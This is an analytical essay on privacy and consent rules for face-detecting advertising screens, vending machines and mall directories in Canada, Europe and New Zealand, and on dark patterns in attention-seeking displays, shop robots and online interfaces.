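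A public body in Ontario may collect personal information only if a statute expressly authorises it, if the purpose is law enforcement, or if the collection is necessary to run a lawful activity properly. Consent is not one of these grounds, so Gayle did not decide the case on it, and even a well-designed opt-in button would not have made the machines lawful. Information that is merely helpful fails the necessity test. The regulator decided in 2024 that McMaster University met this test when software recorded students sitting exams at home during the pandemic, because no invigilator was in the room. A vending machine, however, can sell a snack without knowing the buyer's age. The students had also received no notice, so they could not choose to buy their snacks elsewhere or stay out of the camera's range.

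Nobody at the university could have given notice of the face detection, because nobody there knew about it. The university had a contract with Adaria, a vending firm, which obtained the machines from the confectioner Mars. Mars had ordered them from Invenda, which had installed another company's face-detection software. Adaria also seems to have been unaware of the data collection. The contract contained all the standard privacy clauses. Consent needs somebody who can explain to people what they are agreeing to, and in a chain of suppliers like this, that person may know no more than the passers-by.

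### What the courts decided in *Cleaver*

Cleaver and Kieres wanted to sue Cadillac Fairview on behalf of everyone who had viewed the directories. In *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2025), Justice Forth of the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused to let the case proceed as a class action. She found "no basis in fact" for the claims that the cameras had recorded facial images or that the software had created biometric and personal information from them. This seems to directly contradict the commissioners.

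It is narrower than that because of what she could treat as evidence. She admitted the commissioners' report as background but not as proof that its contents were true. The shoppers' software expert had based his account of the capture on that report, without examining the software, so she could not rely on him either. That left Zhang, who had converted 35 photographs of the two men into numerical representations and searched the database for the closest matches. None of the matches for Cleaver, who used a mall in Vancouver, came from a camera in British Columbia. The matches for Kieres dated from after his trip to Calgary.

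Zhang's experiment is good evidence that nobody could reliably pick a given shopper out of the five million entries. This is a real problem for the commissioners' view that there was a serious possibility someone could. The evidence would be stronger if the two men were known to be in the database. About four in ten directories did not run the software, so either man might have used one of those and not been recorded.

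Forth had to decide whether the case was suitable for a class action, not whether the cameras were lawful or whether anyone had consented to them. Taking the shoppers' allegations as true, she thought some of their claims had a reasonable prospect of success, including one under a British Columbia statute that lets people sue over a violation of privacy without proving damage. Gayle, writing three months later, pointed out that Zhang had described software that captured images of faces. In his view, Forth's finding fits that evidence only if by "recorded" she meant permanently recorded. He also noted that she was referring to the stored numbers when she called the data anonymous, not to the pictures the software had briefly held. His reading makes better sense of the judgment than the alternative, that she thought the cameras had captured nothing.

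The shoppers lost again in August 2026. According to *BC Court Of Appeal* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, the province's Court of Appeal held that the material before it "provided no basis in fact" for the allegation that facial images or biometric information had been recorded. The shoppers had also failed to challenge Forth's finding that a class action was not the best procedure, which alone was enough to defeat their appeal. Mach reported in *BCCA* (2026) that Justice Andrew Mayer also said it was "not apparent that any damage has been occasioned". The ruling rested on the evidence the shoppers had presented, and is weaker than a finding after a trial that no recording took place.

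The lack of demonstrable harm had also counted against the two men in the lower court. They said they felt anxious and helpless and had lost trust in public places. Forth held that these feelings did not amount to an injury in negligence, and that a class action would be disproportionate without demonstrable harm. On the consent-based account, the company had already wronged the shoppers when its software analysed them without asking. A judge can accept that possibility and still find the wrong too slight to justify a court's time, which leaves an operator with little to fear in court.

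### The screens outside Union Station

Toronto's commuters had less opportunity to avoid the cameras. On 2 November 2025 a Reddit user posted pictures of an advertising screen outside the bus terminal at Union Station, with its camera highlighted, and of a printed disclaimer about face detection. The screens belonged to Cineplex Digital Media, whose sale to the American firm Creative Realities was completed five days later. The title of Global News's *'I didn't sign up for this'* (2025) quotes James Davis, a commuter who had not known there was a camera. Two complaints from Reddit users are central to the consent-based account. One wrote that the screens film people before they can read the fine print. Another wrote "It's not like it's optional", pointing out that this was an entrance to a public bus station.

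Cineplex Digital Media replied that the Quividi software only detects a face and estimates age and sex, stores no images or personal data, and finishes processing in milliseconds. According to Berkovich (2025), in *Canada Opens Privacy Probe Into DooH Screens Near Toronto's Union Station*, the company also said it used the system solely to measure audiences and had sought the federal regulator's guidance. But Smalley, in *Canada's privacy regulator to probe billboards equipped with facial scanning tech*, describes the same screens as using face detection for targeted advertising. The public accounts do not settle which description is right. Charles Finlay, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, said that believing the company required "a leap of faith". Cadillac Fairview's experience supports him, since that company had also assured investigators that it kept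 only anonymous estimates, apparently without knowing what its supplier had stored.

Unlike the malls and the university, Cineplex Digital Media had put up a notice that mentioned the technology. That is an improvement, but it falls far short of Simmons's standards. A commuter close enough to read the notice may already be on camera, so she has no time to object. She also has no obvious way to object, though one Reddit user suggested putting tape over the lens. Letting people opt out with a gesture would not help those who had missed the notice. And a commuter who stays away from the entrance may miss her bus. This puts her much closer than the mall shopper to Hume's man on the ship, though she stands to lose far less than he does.

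The message box that the commissioners proposed for the malls would not work here, because people hurrying past the screen to catch a bus have no reason to stop and press a button. If every one of them has to give express consent, the operator cannot lawfully run the camera at all, and a vote among the passengers would not replace each person's consent. Operators would say that this shows the requirement is absurd, given how little an anonymous age estimate reveals. Strict supporters of the consent-based account would reply that nobody is entitled to run a camera, and that the commissioners gave Cadillac Fairview the same choice when they told it to get consent or stop.

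The federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation in December 2025, after complaints from individuals, into whether the screens comply with the federal privacy law for businesses, according to Global News' *Canada's privacy commissioner probing facial detection ads near Union Station* (2025). Ontario's commissioner had said in November that it was considering its own investigation. A year later there was no sign of a published decision from either.

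### Agreeing to a camera and agreeing to a message

No regulator in these cases has ruled on whether a message was manipulative. The cameras at the malls and at Waterloo mainly measured audiences, and the investigators did not describe any directory or vending machine that tailored its display to a viewer's face. The commissioners' authority also comes from laws about personal information, so they have little power over persuasion that uses none.

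Another part of the Cadillac Fairview investigation shows the limits of that authority. The company's malls also located visitors' phones to within a zone of several shops, partly to work out what its properties were worth to advertisers. The commissioners decided that this needed no consent because nobody could practically link a location to the phone's owner. They noticed that the company was asking for permission to send "special location-based offers", which it was not sending, and it removed the wording on their recommendation. They said that if the company ever linked detailed locations to people's accounts, they would expect a prominent notice, express consent and an easy way to opt out, but they did not discuss what the offers might say.

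Suppose Cadillac Fairview had installed the message box and a shopper had pressed "yes", agreeing to let a camera analyse her face for statistics. Her agreement would not cover using the estimate to move an expensive shop up her search results on the map, because that is a different purpose. The company could add the new purpose to the box, perhaps as "to show you relevant offers", but she would learn almost nothing from that phrase about how the offers were meant to influence her. If they worked by exploiting something she had not noticed, a proper explanation might spoil the effect, so an operator who wanted to manipulate her would have a reason to be vague.

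Anyone who makes consent the standard must also explain why a tailored advertisement needs permission when an ordinary poster does not. The obvious reason is that tailoring uses information about the viewer that she did not offer. This fits the Canadian findings well, but it means the wrong lies in taking the information. An operator who chose messages by the weather or by train delays would then need nobody's consent, however unfair the messages were. Another possible reason is that people have a claim against any deliberate influence aimed at them in particular. A shop assistant persuading a customer would then need permission too, unless there is a way to tell fair influence from unfair, and consent does not provide one.

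Canadian law has a test that covers purpose as well as consent. Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that organisations may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. He was speaking about businesses that use it to tailor the price or offer they present to someone, which is close to choosing an advertisement for that person. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee* (2026) announces a consultation on the practice, with guidance to follow in the new year. That guidance could specify when an offer is inappropriate even though the customer agreed to the use of her data. It would still apply only to personal information, and the companies behind the mall directories, vending machines and station screens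 have all described their data as anonymous.

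## Europe and New Zealand: limits on billboards with cameras

Years before Toronto's commuters discovered cameras in advertising screens, a Twitter user noticed what looked like a lens in a digital advertising column on a Dutch station platform. The national railway, NS, confirmed that the columns contained cameras. Amsterdam Centraal alone had 35 columns with working cameras, according to Security Management's *Privacywaakhond onderzoekt camera's reclamezuilen op NS-station*. NS and Exterion Media, the company behind the columns, said the cameras counted people and measured how long they looked at the advertisements, and nobody stored the images. Members of parliament asked whether companies should need an express opt-in before tracking people. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, ministers said they had no indication that anyone was linking people's images to signals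 from their devices.

In 2018, after reports from worried citizens, the Dutch data protection authority explained the law to the advertising industry. Security Management's *Toestemming vereist voor filmen uit billboard* reports the authority's position that companies filming passers-by from advertising columns must "almost always" ask their permission. Operators don't need permission if the camera counts people and registers only their outlines, but they do if they want a sharp picture, for instance to scan what people look like and adapt the advertisements. The authority suggested using an app or a QR code, so that the operator could film only people who scanned the code and agreed.

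That suggestion is difficult to carry out on a platform, because a camera films everyone in front of it. To film only the people who have agreed, the operator would need a marked spot for them to step onto, away from everyone else. People hurrying to a train would have no more reason to stop there than to answer a message box like the one proposed for the Canadian malls. The exemption for outlines is more practical, but an outline hardly shows whether someone is looking at the advertisement, which was part of what Exterion was measuring.

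The authority urged the industry to take measures and said it would investigate any complaints. This approach relies heavily on passers-by, who can complain only if they notice the camera.

### Authorisation before installation

In Canada, the cameras in the malls and the vending machines came to light when a screen malfunctioned. French law had a way to catch such devices earlier. The Environment Code requires authorisation from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, for any system that automatically measures an advertisement's audience or analyses the type or behaviour of people passing close to it. The Council of State (2017), France's highest administrative court, quoted this wording when it applied the rule. The provision does not mention personal data, so as worded it covers even a device that only counts people. An operator therefore can't avoid scrutiny by declaring its data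 anonymous, and the CNIL can examine the device before anyone walks past it.

In February 2015, JCDecaux, the company whose advertising panels Grenoble removed, asked the CNIL for authorisation to put six Wi-Fi boxes on its advertising furniture for four weeks. The furniture stood on the plaza at La Défense, the business district outside Paris. Each box would detect phones within 25 metres by their MAC addresses, the network identifiers that phones give out when their Wi-Fi is on. The CNIL refused, and JCDecaux challenged the refusal in court.

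JCDecaux argued that it would make the identifiers anonymous. It planned to cut the last half-byte off each address, add extra characters and use a secret key to turn the result into a code. Half a byte has only 16 possible values, so the shortened address would still have narrowed a phone down to one of 16. The other steps could keep outsiders from tracing the code back to the phone, but the Council of State found that JCDecaux itself could still link records about the same person. It needed those links to measure how often people returned and which routes they took between billboards. The judges held that data are anonymous only if nobody can single out a person or link two records about her, and they upheld the refusal in February 2017.

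This test is stricter than the main question in the Canadian lawsuit, which was whether an expert could find two particular shoppers in a database. A French court would have asked whether anyone could use the five million strings of numbers to link one visit to another, even if nobody could identify the visitor.

### The right to object

In January 2022, the CNIL published a draft position on "augmented" cameras, which are ordinary cameras with software that analyses the picture automatically. The final version followed in July. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations use personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The draft ruled out this justification for devices that sort people by age or sex to target advertisements, and for devices that sort people by emotion. According to IAPP's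 *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras*, the regulator could not identify another suitable legal basis for these uses, whereas the Dutch authority had left open the possibility of permission.

Retailers objected. PERIFEM, a trade body for French shops and malls, argued in its *Réponse à consultation* (2022) that the GDPR restricts automated profiling only when it has legal effects on people or affects them in a similarly significant way, and advertisements rarely do either. But under the official guidance that PERIFEM quoted, an effect is significant if it could significantly alter someone's behaviour or choices. The industry's suppliers advertise higher sales, and the better tailoring works, the harder it is to argue that its effects are insignificant.

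The CNIL's broader concern about these cameras is the right to object, which the GDPR says people must be able to exercise effectively and "at any time". CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024), a summary of the law, explains that people can't exercise this right with most augmented cameras. The cameras capture everyone who enters their field of view, and can't avoid or stop capturing someone who has objected. Allowing objections would also defeat the purpose of some devices, such as a security camera that a thief could opt out of.

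In France, an operator that cannot give people a way to object needs a law or regulation that justifies setting aside their right to do so and provides safeguards. Parliament passed such a law for the 2024 Olympics. It allowed software to look for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects and fires, in a trial that ran until the end of March 2025. Local authorities can now adopt such regulations within their own powers, though not for policing. France thus relies on a collective decision where individuals cannot refuse, but that decision must be justified. A council would probably struggle to justify overriding commuters' objections for the sake of advertising.

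An exemption for statistics lets an operator exclude the right to object if the camera produces only aggregate, anonymous figures, and if either objections would make those figures unreliable or there is no workable way to object. The CNIL gives the example of a transport company that counts metro passengers to show them which trains are emptiest. The figures may inform later decisions, but the system's purpose must not be to make immediate ones. A screen that estimates a commuter's age and switches to a mortgage advertisement makes an immediate decision about her, so this exemption does not cover it.

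This comes closer to regulating persuasion than the Dutch rule does, because whether a camera is lawful depends on what the operator does with its estimates. It still leaves room for slower tailoring. OOH Today's *Are Using Cameras on Billboards to Measure Data and Demographics Privacy Violations?* distinguishes between adapting an advertisement directly to a passer-by and showing it at times when its target audience tends to pass. An authorised operator could learn from Monday's figures that an anxious headline about pensions holds attention at half past eight, and run it at the same time on Tuesday. IAPP reports that the draft required operators to apply any such measure to a different group from the people they had filmed. That condition is difficult to meet on a platform where many of the same people stand every morning.

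### How to refuse a camera

The exemption for statistics also applies when the available ways to object would be more intrusive than the counting itself. This can easily happen, because the system has to film a person to detect her refusal. If crossing one's arms means "no", for example, it has to film a commuter, find her body and interpret her movement before it can exclude her, and it has to do the same to everyone around her to check whether they are objecting too. Her refusal can still prevent the age estimate and the tailored advertisement, but it comes too late to prevent the filming.

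Companies had proposed gestures of this kind, as well as distinctive signs or clothing. The CNIL's draft rightly rejected them as an excessive constraint on individuals. A commuter would have to repeat the gesture in front of strangers at every screen on her way to work to keep the privacy she had before the cameras were installed.

PERIFEM quotes a stricter test that European data protection authorities have for video surveillance in general. Unless the operator has compelling grounds to continue, it must either be able to stop the camera from processing someone's data as soon as she asks, or mark off the area so that people agree before they go in. It can use the second option only if people are not normally entitled to enter the area. Commuters are entitled to use a station entrance, so walking past a sign there would not count as agreement under this test. A large sign at a distance would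 give them time to turn round, which the small print at Toronto's Union Station did not, but it would mainly help people who have another way in and those who want to complain.

PERIFEM proposed putting a QR code at the shop door, which customers could scan to switch the system off before they came into view. Switching the camera off for everyone would solve the problem, but in a busy station somebody would probably object every few minutes and the camera would hardly ever run. If the code switched the system off only for the person who scanned it, the camera would have to recognise her in order to ignore her, which would turn an anonymous age estimator into something closer to face recognition. Customers without a smartphone could not object.

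To opt out of phone tracking, people also have to give the company the identifier they don't want it to have. Mondaq's *CNIL Details Rules on Audience and Traffic Measuring in Publicly Accessible Areas* describes two ways for people to opt out of having their phones counted. They can enter the phone's MAC address on a website or in an app, or connect to a Wi-Fi network with a name such as "wifi_tracking_optout", which collects the address automatically. Either way, the company must be able to recognise the address later to leave it out.

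A route without cameras avoids this because people can use it without identifying themselves. PERIFEM called alternative routes easy and practical. AGORA (2023), a group of professionals who answered the same consultation, said many operators found it impossible to provide one. Both could be right, since a supermarket with two entrances can keep one free of cameras, but a metro corridor usually has no other corridor beside it. Even where an alternative route exists, people who object to the cameras have to make the detour.

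Operators can also limit the detail their cameras capture. RATP (2023), the Paris transport operator, said it made its cameras less intrusive by adjusting their position or the resolution of their images. According to Célestin Hernandez of the CNIL's research laboratory, the usual industry thresholds are about 25 pixels per metre of the scene to detect a person, 62 to make out features such as clothing, 125 to recognise someone and 250 to identify them with high confidence. At 125 pixels per metre, a face 15 centimetres wide covers about 19 pixels, close to the 20-pixel minimum that Ontario's investigator used for the vending machines. An operator who only wants to count people could therefore use a fifth of the resolution needed to recognise someone.

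Hernandez (2025), in *"Reduced" sensors*, warns that face-blurring software has to find faces before it can blur them, so a clear picture exists for at least a moment. Thermal cameras avoid this by sensing heat instead of visible light. They can detect and follow people almost as well as ordinary cameras, and they generally reveal less about people's identities. A low-resolution heat sensor is the most convincing available remedy for counting people, because it gives them little to object to.

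It achieves this by giving up most of the tailoring, since a warm shape does not show whether someone is the right age for a mortgage. It could still make a screen flash or play a sound whenever somebody slowed down. Rules about personal data would do little to restrict that screen, however hard the advertisement was to ignore.

Even if a commuter could opt out of the camera completely, she would still see the advertisements the software selected for the man next to her.

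### Face scanning in Czech tobacconists

The Czech tobacconist chain Traficon has been scanning faces to target advertisements since the summer of 2026, after tests that began in March, according to Trojánek's article for the digital-rights group IuRe, *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá* (2026). When someone in the shop appears to be under age, the cameras alert staff to take more care when selling cigarettes and alcohol, and the screens stop advertising both until that person leaves. The software also lets advertisers choose an audience by age and sex. One newspaper described women seeing Cartier jewellery, men seeing motorcycles and children seeing LEGO.

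A Traficon spokesman, Mr Kulich, told the newspaper the company used the system to protect minors, not for marketing. But in June the chain's marketing director, David Zeman, said the company wanted to understand how the time, place and context of an advertisement affected customers' behaviour. He also said the system did not store personal data or process them further, and had no database or history of visits.

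Trojánek accepts this last reply, on the grounds that the system only makes estimates, and suggests that people who dislike it avoid the shops. IuRe is usually tougher, and credits its own criticism with helping to get face recognition at Prague's airport switched off in 2025, but here it concedes too much. The CNIL considers that the GDPR, which also applies to Czech shops, covers the analysis of a recognisable person even if the operator destroys the picture immediately. Ontario's investigator took a similar view of the vending machines. Trojánek reports no action against Traficon by the Czech data protection authority.

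The CNIL considered a very similar device in July 2025, when it rejected cameras that estimate customers' ages in French tobacconists. Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard?* (2025) explains that the regulator found the cameras neither necessary nor proportionate, and objected that customers could not refuse facial analysis when buying something. PPC Land's *French data watchdog rejects AI age cameras in tobacco shops* reports that shopkeepers using the cameras still had a legal duty to check ages, and that the cameras posed risks to fundamental rights even without storing data. The CNIL has no authority over Czech shops, but its reasoning applies to Traficon's alerts with little change.

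Hiding tobacco advertisements from children is a better purpose than selling jewellery, and on the harm-based account it counts in Traficon's favour. But the company could do this without a camera by not advertising tobacco or alcohol on its screens at all. The camera lets it protect children without losing revenue from adult customers. A camera with errors like those in the Hong Kong audit would still fail to identify some children.

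The LEGO example is also hard to reconcile with protecting minors. Once the software detects a child, the operator can charge a toy company to show that child an advert. Children are less able than adults to recognise a sales pitch. *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces*, a summary of the final version, lists targeted advertising in places popular with minors among the CNIL's examples of riskier uses of augmented cameras.

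### Limits on what software may infer

New Zealand has tried a rule that relies much less on consent. In 2023, Westfield malls in Auckland and Christchurch had "SmartScreens" that used Quividi's software to estimate shoppers' age, sex and mood. *Facial detection used by Westfield malls for targeted advertising* (O'Shea, 2023) describes a 2019 Samsung phone campaign on the same type of screen in Australian malls. Women aged 44 and under saw a slogan about having enough data for an "insta-habit", while older women read that they could "shop till you drop". Men saw an offer to stream Premier League football, with a picture of a man about their age. Quividi reported that engagement rose by 82% among older men and 56% among older women.

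A colleague of O'Shea's found a sign at the Christchurch mall saying that cameras might be in use "for your safety", the same incomplete explanation given on the doors of the Canadian malls. New Zealand's Privacy Act required businesses to take reasonable steps to tell people what data they were collecting, but made exceptions, including for data that would not identify anyone. The privacy commissioner's office recommended telling customers anyway, so that they could make an informed choice about the targeting. The malls' owner, Scentre Group, did not answer when asked whether it was relying on an exception.

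In 2025 the commissioner issued the Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which came into force that November. The code requires organisations to justify their use of biometric technology and be open about it. With some exceptions, it also bars them from using the technology to infer people's emotions, or characteristics such as their ethnicity or sex. The Samsung campaign sorted shoppers by sex, which a rule like this would prohibit however clear the mall's signs were.

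A limit on inference suits a shared space better than a right to object. The operator may not make the inference about anyone, so passers-by don't have to cross their arms or scan a code to opt out, and those who missed the sign are protected too. Unlike a rule based on what shoppers expect, the limit does not weaken as people get used to cameras. It also applies without anyone having to show how the message affected its audience, which the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation requires.

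A rule of this kind also prevents harmless tailoring. The Samsung slogans relied on stereotypes, but reading about football instead of shopping probably made nobody worse off. Some shoppers might prefer advertisements for things they could wear, and under the rule they can't simply agree to receive them. A supporter of the consent-based account could reasonably call this paternalistic, but a shopper who agrees to the estimate can't agree on behalf of the people beside her.

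The limit could be difficult to enforce when software doesn't label faces. Older software first labels a face, for example as "female, 45 or over", and then looks up the advertisement for that label, so an investigator can find the label in the records. A newer system could learn directly from pictures which advertisement holds which viewer's attention, without producing a label. It might show different advertisements to men and women although nobody had told it to distinguish them. A regulator would have to test what the system showed to different people and decide whether a pattern in the results amounts to inferring their sex.

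Operators can also get similar information from phone data, and a limit on biometric inference does not affect this. Big Brother Watch showed that British companies use phone data to choose billboards. Trojánek describes a Czech equivalent, a planning tool from the billboard company BigBoard that uses data on the movements, behaviour and interests of millions of O2's mobile customers. Those customers have agreed to the commercial use of their data, although he thinks many do so more or less automatically.

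The code's restriction on emotions is its most direct limit on manipulation. Gehan Gunasekara, a privacy lawyer at the University of Auckland, told O'Shea that the Westfield screens were at the lower end of potential harm, but worried that a later system might offer people health products because of the way they walked. A screen that offers loans to people who look distressed would likewise depend on detecting a weakness they have not disclosed. A rule against detecting such weaknesses stops the operator before it shows a message, so nobody has to judge whether the message is manipulative. But a lender could still reach people in distress by putting a screen in a hospital waiting room and showing everyone the same advertisement.

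## Displays and robots that pursue a passer-by's attention

A display can pursue a passer-by's attention using very little information about her. Software can work out from her distance and the direction of her head that she has slowed down, looked, lost interest and started to walk on. It can change the picture at each point to keep her there.

*Proxemic Peddler* (Wang, Boring and Greenberg, 2012) describes a prototype display that pursued a passer-by's attention. "Proxemic" refers to the distances people keep from one another, which vary with how closely they want to deal with each other. The three University of Calgary computer scientists modelled the display on a street peddler because a good peddler watches how people respond and adjusts his pitch. The prototype was a 52-inch touch screen that sold books, using material from Amazon's website.

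The prototype used six phases from an earlier model of how people come to use a public screen: a person passes by, looks and reacts, moves a little to see whether the screen responds, engages with it directly, comes back to it, and takes some action afterwards. The prototype treated these phases as steps towards a sale. While someone was passing, a strip of products raced across the bottom of the screen, because rapid movement can draw the eye involuntarily. When the person slowed down or looked, the strip slowed enough to be read. As the person came closer, the screen showed products picked partly from their shopping history and partly from what the shop most wanted to sell. Up close, the person could read a description and touch the screen to buy.

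Wang and colleagues also planned for people who lose interest. If a shopper looked away but stayed where she was, the product on the screen shook. If she began to leave, the screen showed large pictures of different products. The software tracked the order of events, so it could respond differently to a glance from someone arriving than to one from someone leaving.

The display tried only once to regain her attention. *Dark Patterns in Proxemic Interactions* (Greenberg, Boring and colleagues, 2014) describes a far more aggressive earlier version, which flashed, shouted at passers-by and grew more insistent the more they ignored it. The two versions treated people very differently, but it would be hard to write a rule about sensors that distinguished between them, since both relied on detecting whether somebody was paying attention.

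The prototype could follow only one person at a time, and that person had to wear markers for motion-capture cameras. The researchers had not yet tried it in public, so the work does not show whether shaking a book brings anyone back. The markers are no longer a serious obstacle, because cameras like those in the Hong Kong metro can measure engagement with a screen without them.

### Dark patterns at close range

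Two of the prototype's designers, Greenberg and Boring, then studied how such displays could go wrong, working with two other researchers. They described eight dark patterns, five of which directly concern passers-by.

The captive-audience pattern targets people at a moment when leaving is hard. A person enters a place to do something that takes a certain time, and a system that senses her there starts doing something she did not ask for. One company sold mirrors for public washrooms that played a full-screen advertisement for six seconds when somebody stepped up to them. Another put screens above urinals and estimated that each user was captive for about 55 seconds. Some cash machines showed advertisements while customers waited for their cards, which they could have lost by walking away.

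The attention grabber detects a passer-by and acts to get and keep her attention. A Nikon billboard in a Seoul subway station showed life-size photographers whose flashes went off as people walked by, and a red carpet led from it to a camera shop. Greenberg and colleagues found this example entertaining, and many commuters may have agreed.

Bait and switch draws somebody closer with one thing and then replaces it with another, such as a more expensive product. The most interesting example is a bus-stop display by Amnesty International, which showed a man beating a woman until somebody looked straight at it. After a slight delay, so that viewers would notice the change, it showed the couple pretending to be happy. Amnesty used a trick to make the true point that domestic violence happens when nobody is watching.

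Disguised data collection, as in the mall directories, becomes harder to avoid when combined with what the researchers call the milk factor, after the supermarket practice of putting milk at the back so that customers have to walk past everything else. A Japanese vending machine showed advertisements from a distance and revealed its drinks menu only when a customer stood in front of it, close enough for its camera to estimate her age and sex. The machine then recommended drinks based on those estimates.

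Greenberg and colleagues conclude that a person opts in to such systems by entering the space and approaching, whether or not she means to. She can opt out only by leaving. The software treats closeness as a sign of interest, but a commuter walking towards a screen may be heading for the stairs beside it. The inference is even weaker for the vending machine, because customers had to come close to see what they could buy. Calling that step consent would let the machine's designer decide what counts as agreeing.

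One suggestion is that a display could sense how fast people are walking and leave those in a hurry alone. This would be considerate, but the display would have to monitor everyone more closely.

The researchers derived their list from examples in products, laboratory prototypes, their own reflections and fiction, including *Minority Report* and *Black Mirror*. They did not measure anything, and said the technology was too young for an empirical analysis. The list is therefore a good guide to what designers could do in 2014, but it doesn't show how common the patterns were or how well they worked.

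### How often people look at screens

Most people ignore screens, which gives advertisers a reason to pursue their attention. Huang, Koster and Borchers (2008), in *Overcoming Assumptions and Uncovering Practices*, observed 46 large displays at 24 sites in three European cities. People who looked at a display usually did so for one or two seconds. At a travel agency beside the way out of a grocery store, 17 of 105 people glanced at the screen. Inside another agency, where people had come to ask about travel, only three of about 50 did. The researchers warn that these counts are illustrations rather than reliable rates, and that an observer can miss a quick glance.

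Ten years later, Parker, Tomitsch and Kay (2018), in *Does the Public Still Look at Public Displays?*, counted passers-by at 18 displays in Sydney. The share who turned their heads towards ordinary advertising screens and touch-screen directories ranged from 1.8%, at a mall directory one morning, to 20.1%, at an advertising screen in Chinatown one afternoon. In the business district, 5.4% looked in the afternoon at screens of the same type showing the same advertisements. The Chinatown screen stood in a narrow, shaded street and faced people as they came in. Moving an untailored screen to a better spot may therefore win an advertiser more attention than using a camera to tailor what the screen shows.

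Observers who count head turns probably underestimate how much people see. In *Display blindness?*, Dalton, Collins and Marshall (2015) had people wear an eye tracker during a realistic shopping task in a mall. The participants looked at displays more often than the observational studies would predict, but only in short glances and often from quite far away. Wearing the tracker may have made some of them more attentive than usual.

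There is also some evidence that following passers-by gets their attention. Parker and colleagues summarise an experiment by Ackad and others in which parts of a display were more likely to gain attention if they moved along with passers-by. In another experiment, by Beyer and others, moving frames and ellipses on a long screen drew people's attention and steered them to where the researchers wanted them to stand. Both results concern where people look or stand, and neither shows that anyone changed their mind about a product.

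### Robots at the shop door

A robot can go further than a screen because it can approach people. In *How to Approach Humans?* (2009), Satoru Satake and colleagues described a robot that tried to start conversations with people walking through a Japanese shopping mall. A simple version often failed because people did not notice it or were unsure whether it was speaking to them. The improved version predicted where people were going, chose a target, planned a path to meet that person and signalled that it was approaching to talk, and it succeeded significantly more often. The researchers treated the earlier failures as a problem of politeness and coordination, which they partly were, but the improved robot also made it harder for people to walk past without responding.

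Robots with language models are now in shops. For *From Metrics to Meaning*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a childlike, 28-centimetre-tall robot at the entrance to a bedding store in Japan. It greeted people and promoted products on a fixed schedule, and used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to hold conversations. Over 12 days, the researchers alternated between no robot, the robot alone, and the robot on a white display stand with a sample pillow, with four days of each. They coded video of more than 62,000 passers-by.

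| | No robot | Robot | Robot on a stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | 20,180 | 21,938 | 20,035 |
| Stopped | 0.73% | 1.50% | 2.48% |
| Children only, as a share of those who stopped | 3% | 29% | 40% |
| Adults only, as a share of those who stopped | 76% | 25% | 18% |
| Went into the shop, as a share of those who stopped | 32% | 20% | 9% |
| Purchases | 17 | 18 | 13 |

The robot on its stand more than tripled the share of people who stopped, but purchases didn't detectably increase. Based on the percentages, adults without children made about 112 stops with no robot, 81 with the robot and 89 with the robot on its stand, so the whole increase came from children and the people with them. A parent whose child has run up to a talking robot will usually stop too, even if she isn't interested in pillows.

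Shop assistants told Song and colleagues that they held back to avoid interrupting people who were talking to the robot. The assistants approached 20% of those who stopped when there was no robot, but only 5% when it was on the stand. The result might have been different if staff had arranged to take over from the robot, so this trial is weak evidence that such robots can't sell. Earlier field studies that Song and colleagues reviewed consistently found that robots drew more attention and got more people to stop, and in some places people also bought more. On this evidence, it is well established that robots can get people to stop, but whether they change what people buy depends heavily on the setting.

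Trials at events are harder to interpret. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) reports on a humanlike robot at Expo 2025, the world's fair in Osaka. A remote human operator sometimes spoke through it. Visitors walked up to the robot unprompted, answered it and took photographs, and the paper suggests that people in public spaces may accept such a system. But people go to a world's fair to see things like this, and any who disliked the robot could keep away, so they would not have been among the visitors who engaged with it.

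Researchers are also using AI models to decide whom a robot should approach. *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models and models that interpret images can determine when a robot should greet somebody. One response it lists is to watch a person for signs of needing help, such as "appearing confused", before approaching to offer it. This could be very useful to a lost tourist in a station. A shop could use the same method to pick out customers who look unsure of themselves, then have the robot try to persuade them, as chatbots already do online.

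### What online experiments can tell us about a street

The best measurements of dark patterns come from websites. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered almost 2,000 American adults an identity-theft protection plan that they believed would cost them money after a free trial. One group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw acceptance marked as "recommended" and had to go through an extra screen to refuse, and 25.8% accepted. A third group also had to sit through pages of information with a countdown timer and answer a confusing question before refusing, and 41.9% accepted.

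The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one more than doubled sign-ups without doing so. A business that cares about its reputation therefore has good reason to prefer mild pressure. The Calgary researchers made a similar choice when they replaced a screen that shouted with one that shook a book.

Being on guard does not fully protect people, so a warning sign may not be enough. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment by Strahilevitz and others. More than 1,700 people signed up for an imitation video-streaming site and made six choices about privacy. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private settings. Repeated prompts, hard-to-see information, changed defaults and extra clicks led people to give up more privacy, including those who were trying to protect it.

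The techniques that work best online get in the way of users who are trying to do something, which a street display usually can't do to passers-by. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) varied real cookie banners as people browsed the web and found that hiding options behind an extra click had the largest effect, while designs that changed only the appearance had smaller ones. A station poster can't block a passenger's way to her train, but it can use colour, size and movement, which resemble the weaker online techniques. It has only a second or two to catch her attention.

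The online results apply best where a machine controls something people want. A ticket machine, a cash machine or the Japanese vending machine could make refusing an offer slower than accepting it, just as a website can. A mall directory could repeatedly prompt a visitor before showing her the map. The results apply poorly to a screen that people can walk past, so the near-quadrupling in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment is not a good estimate of what a billboard could do.

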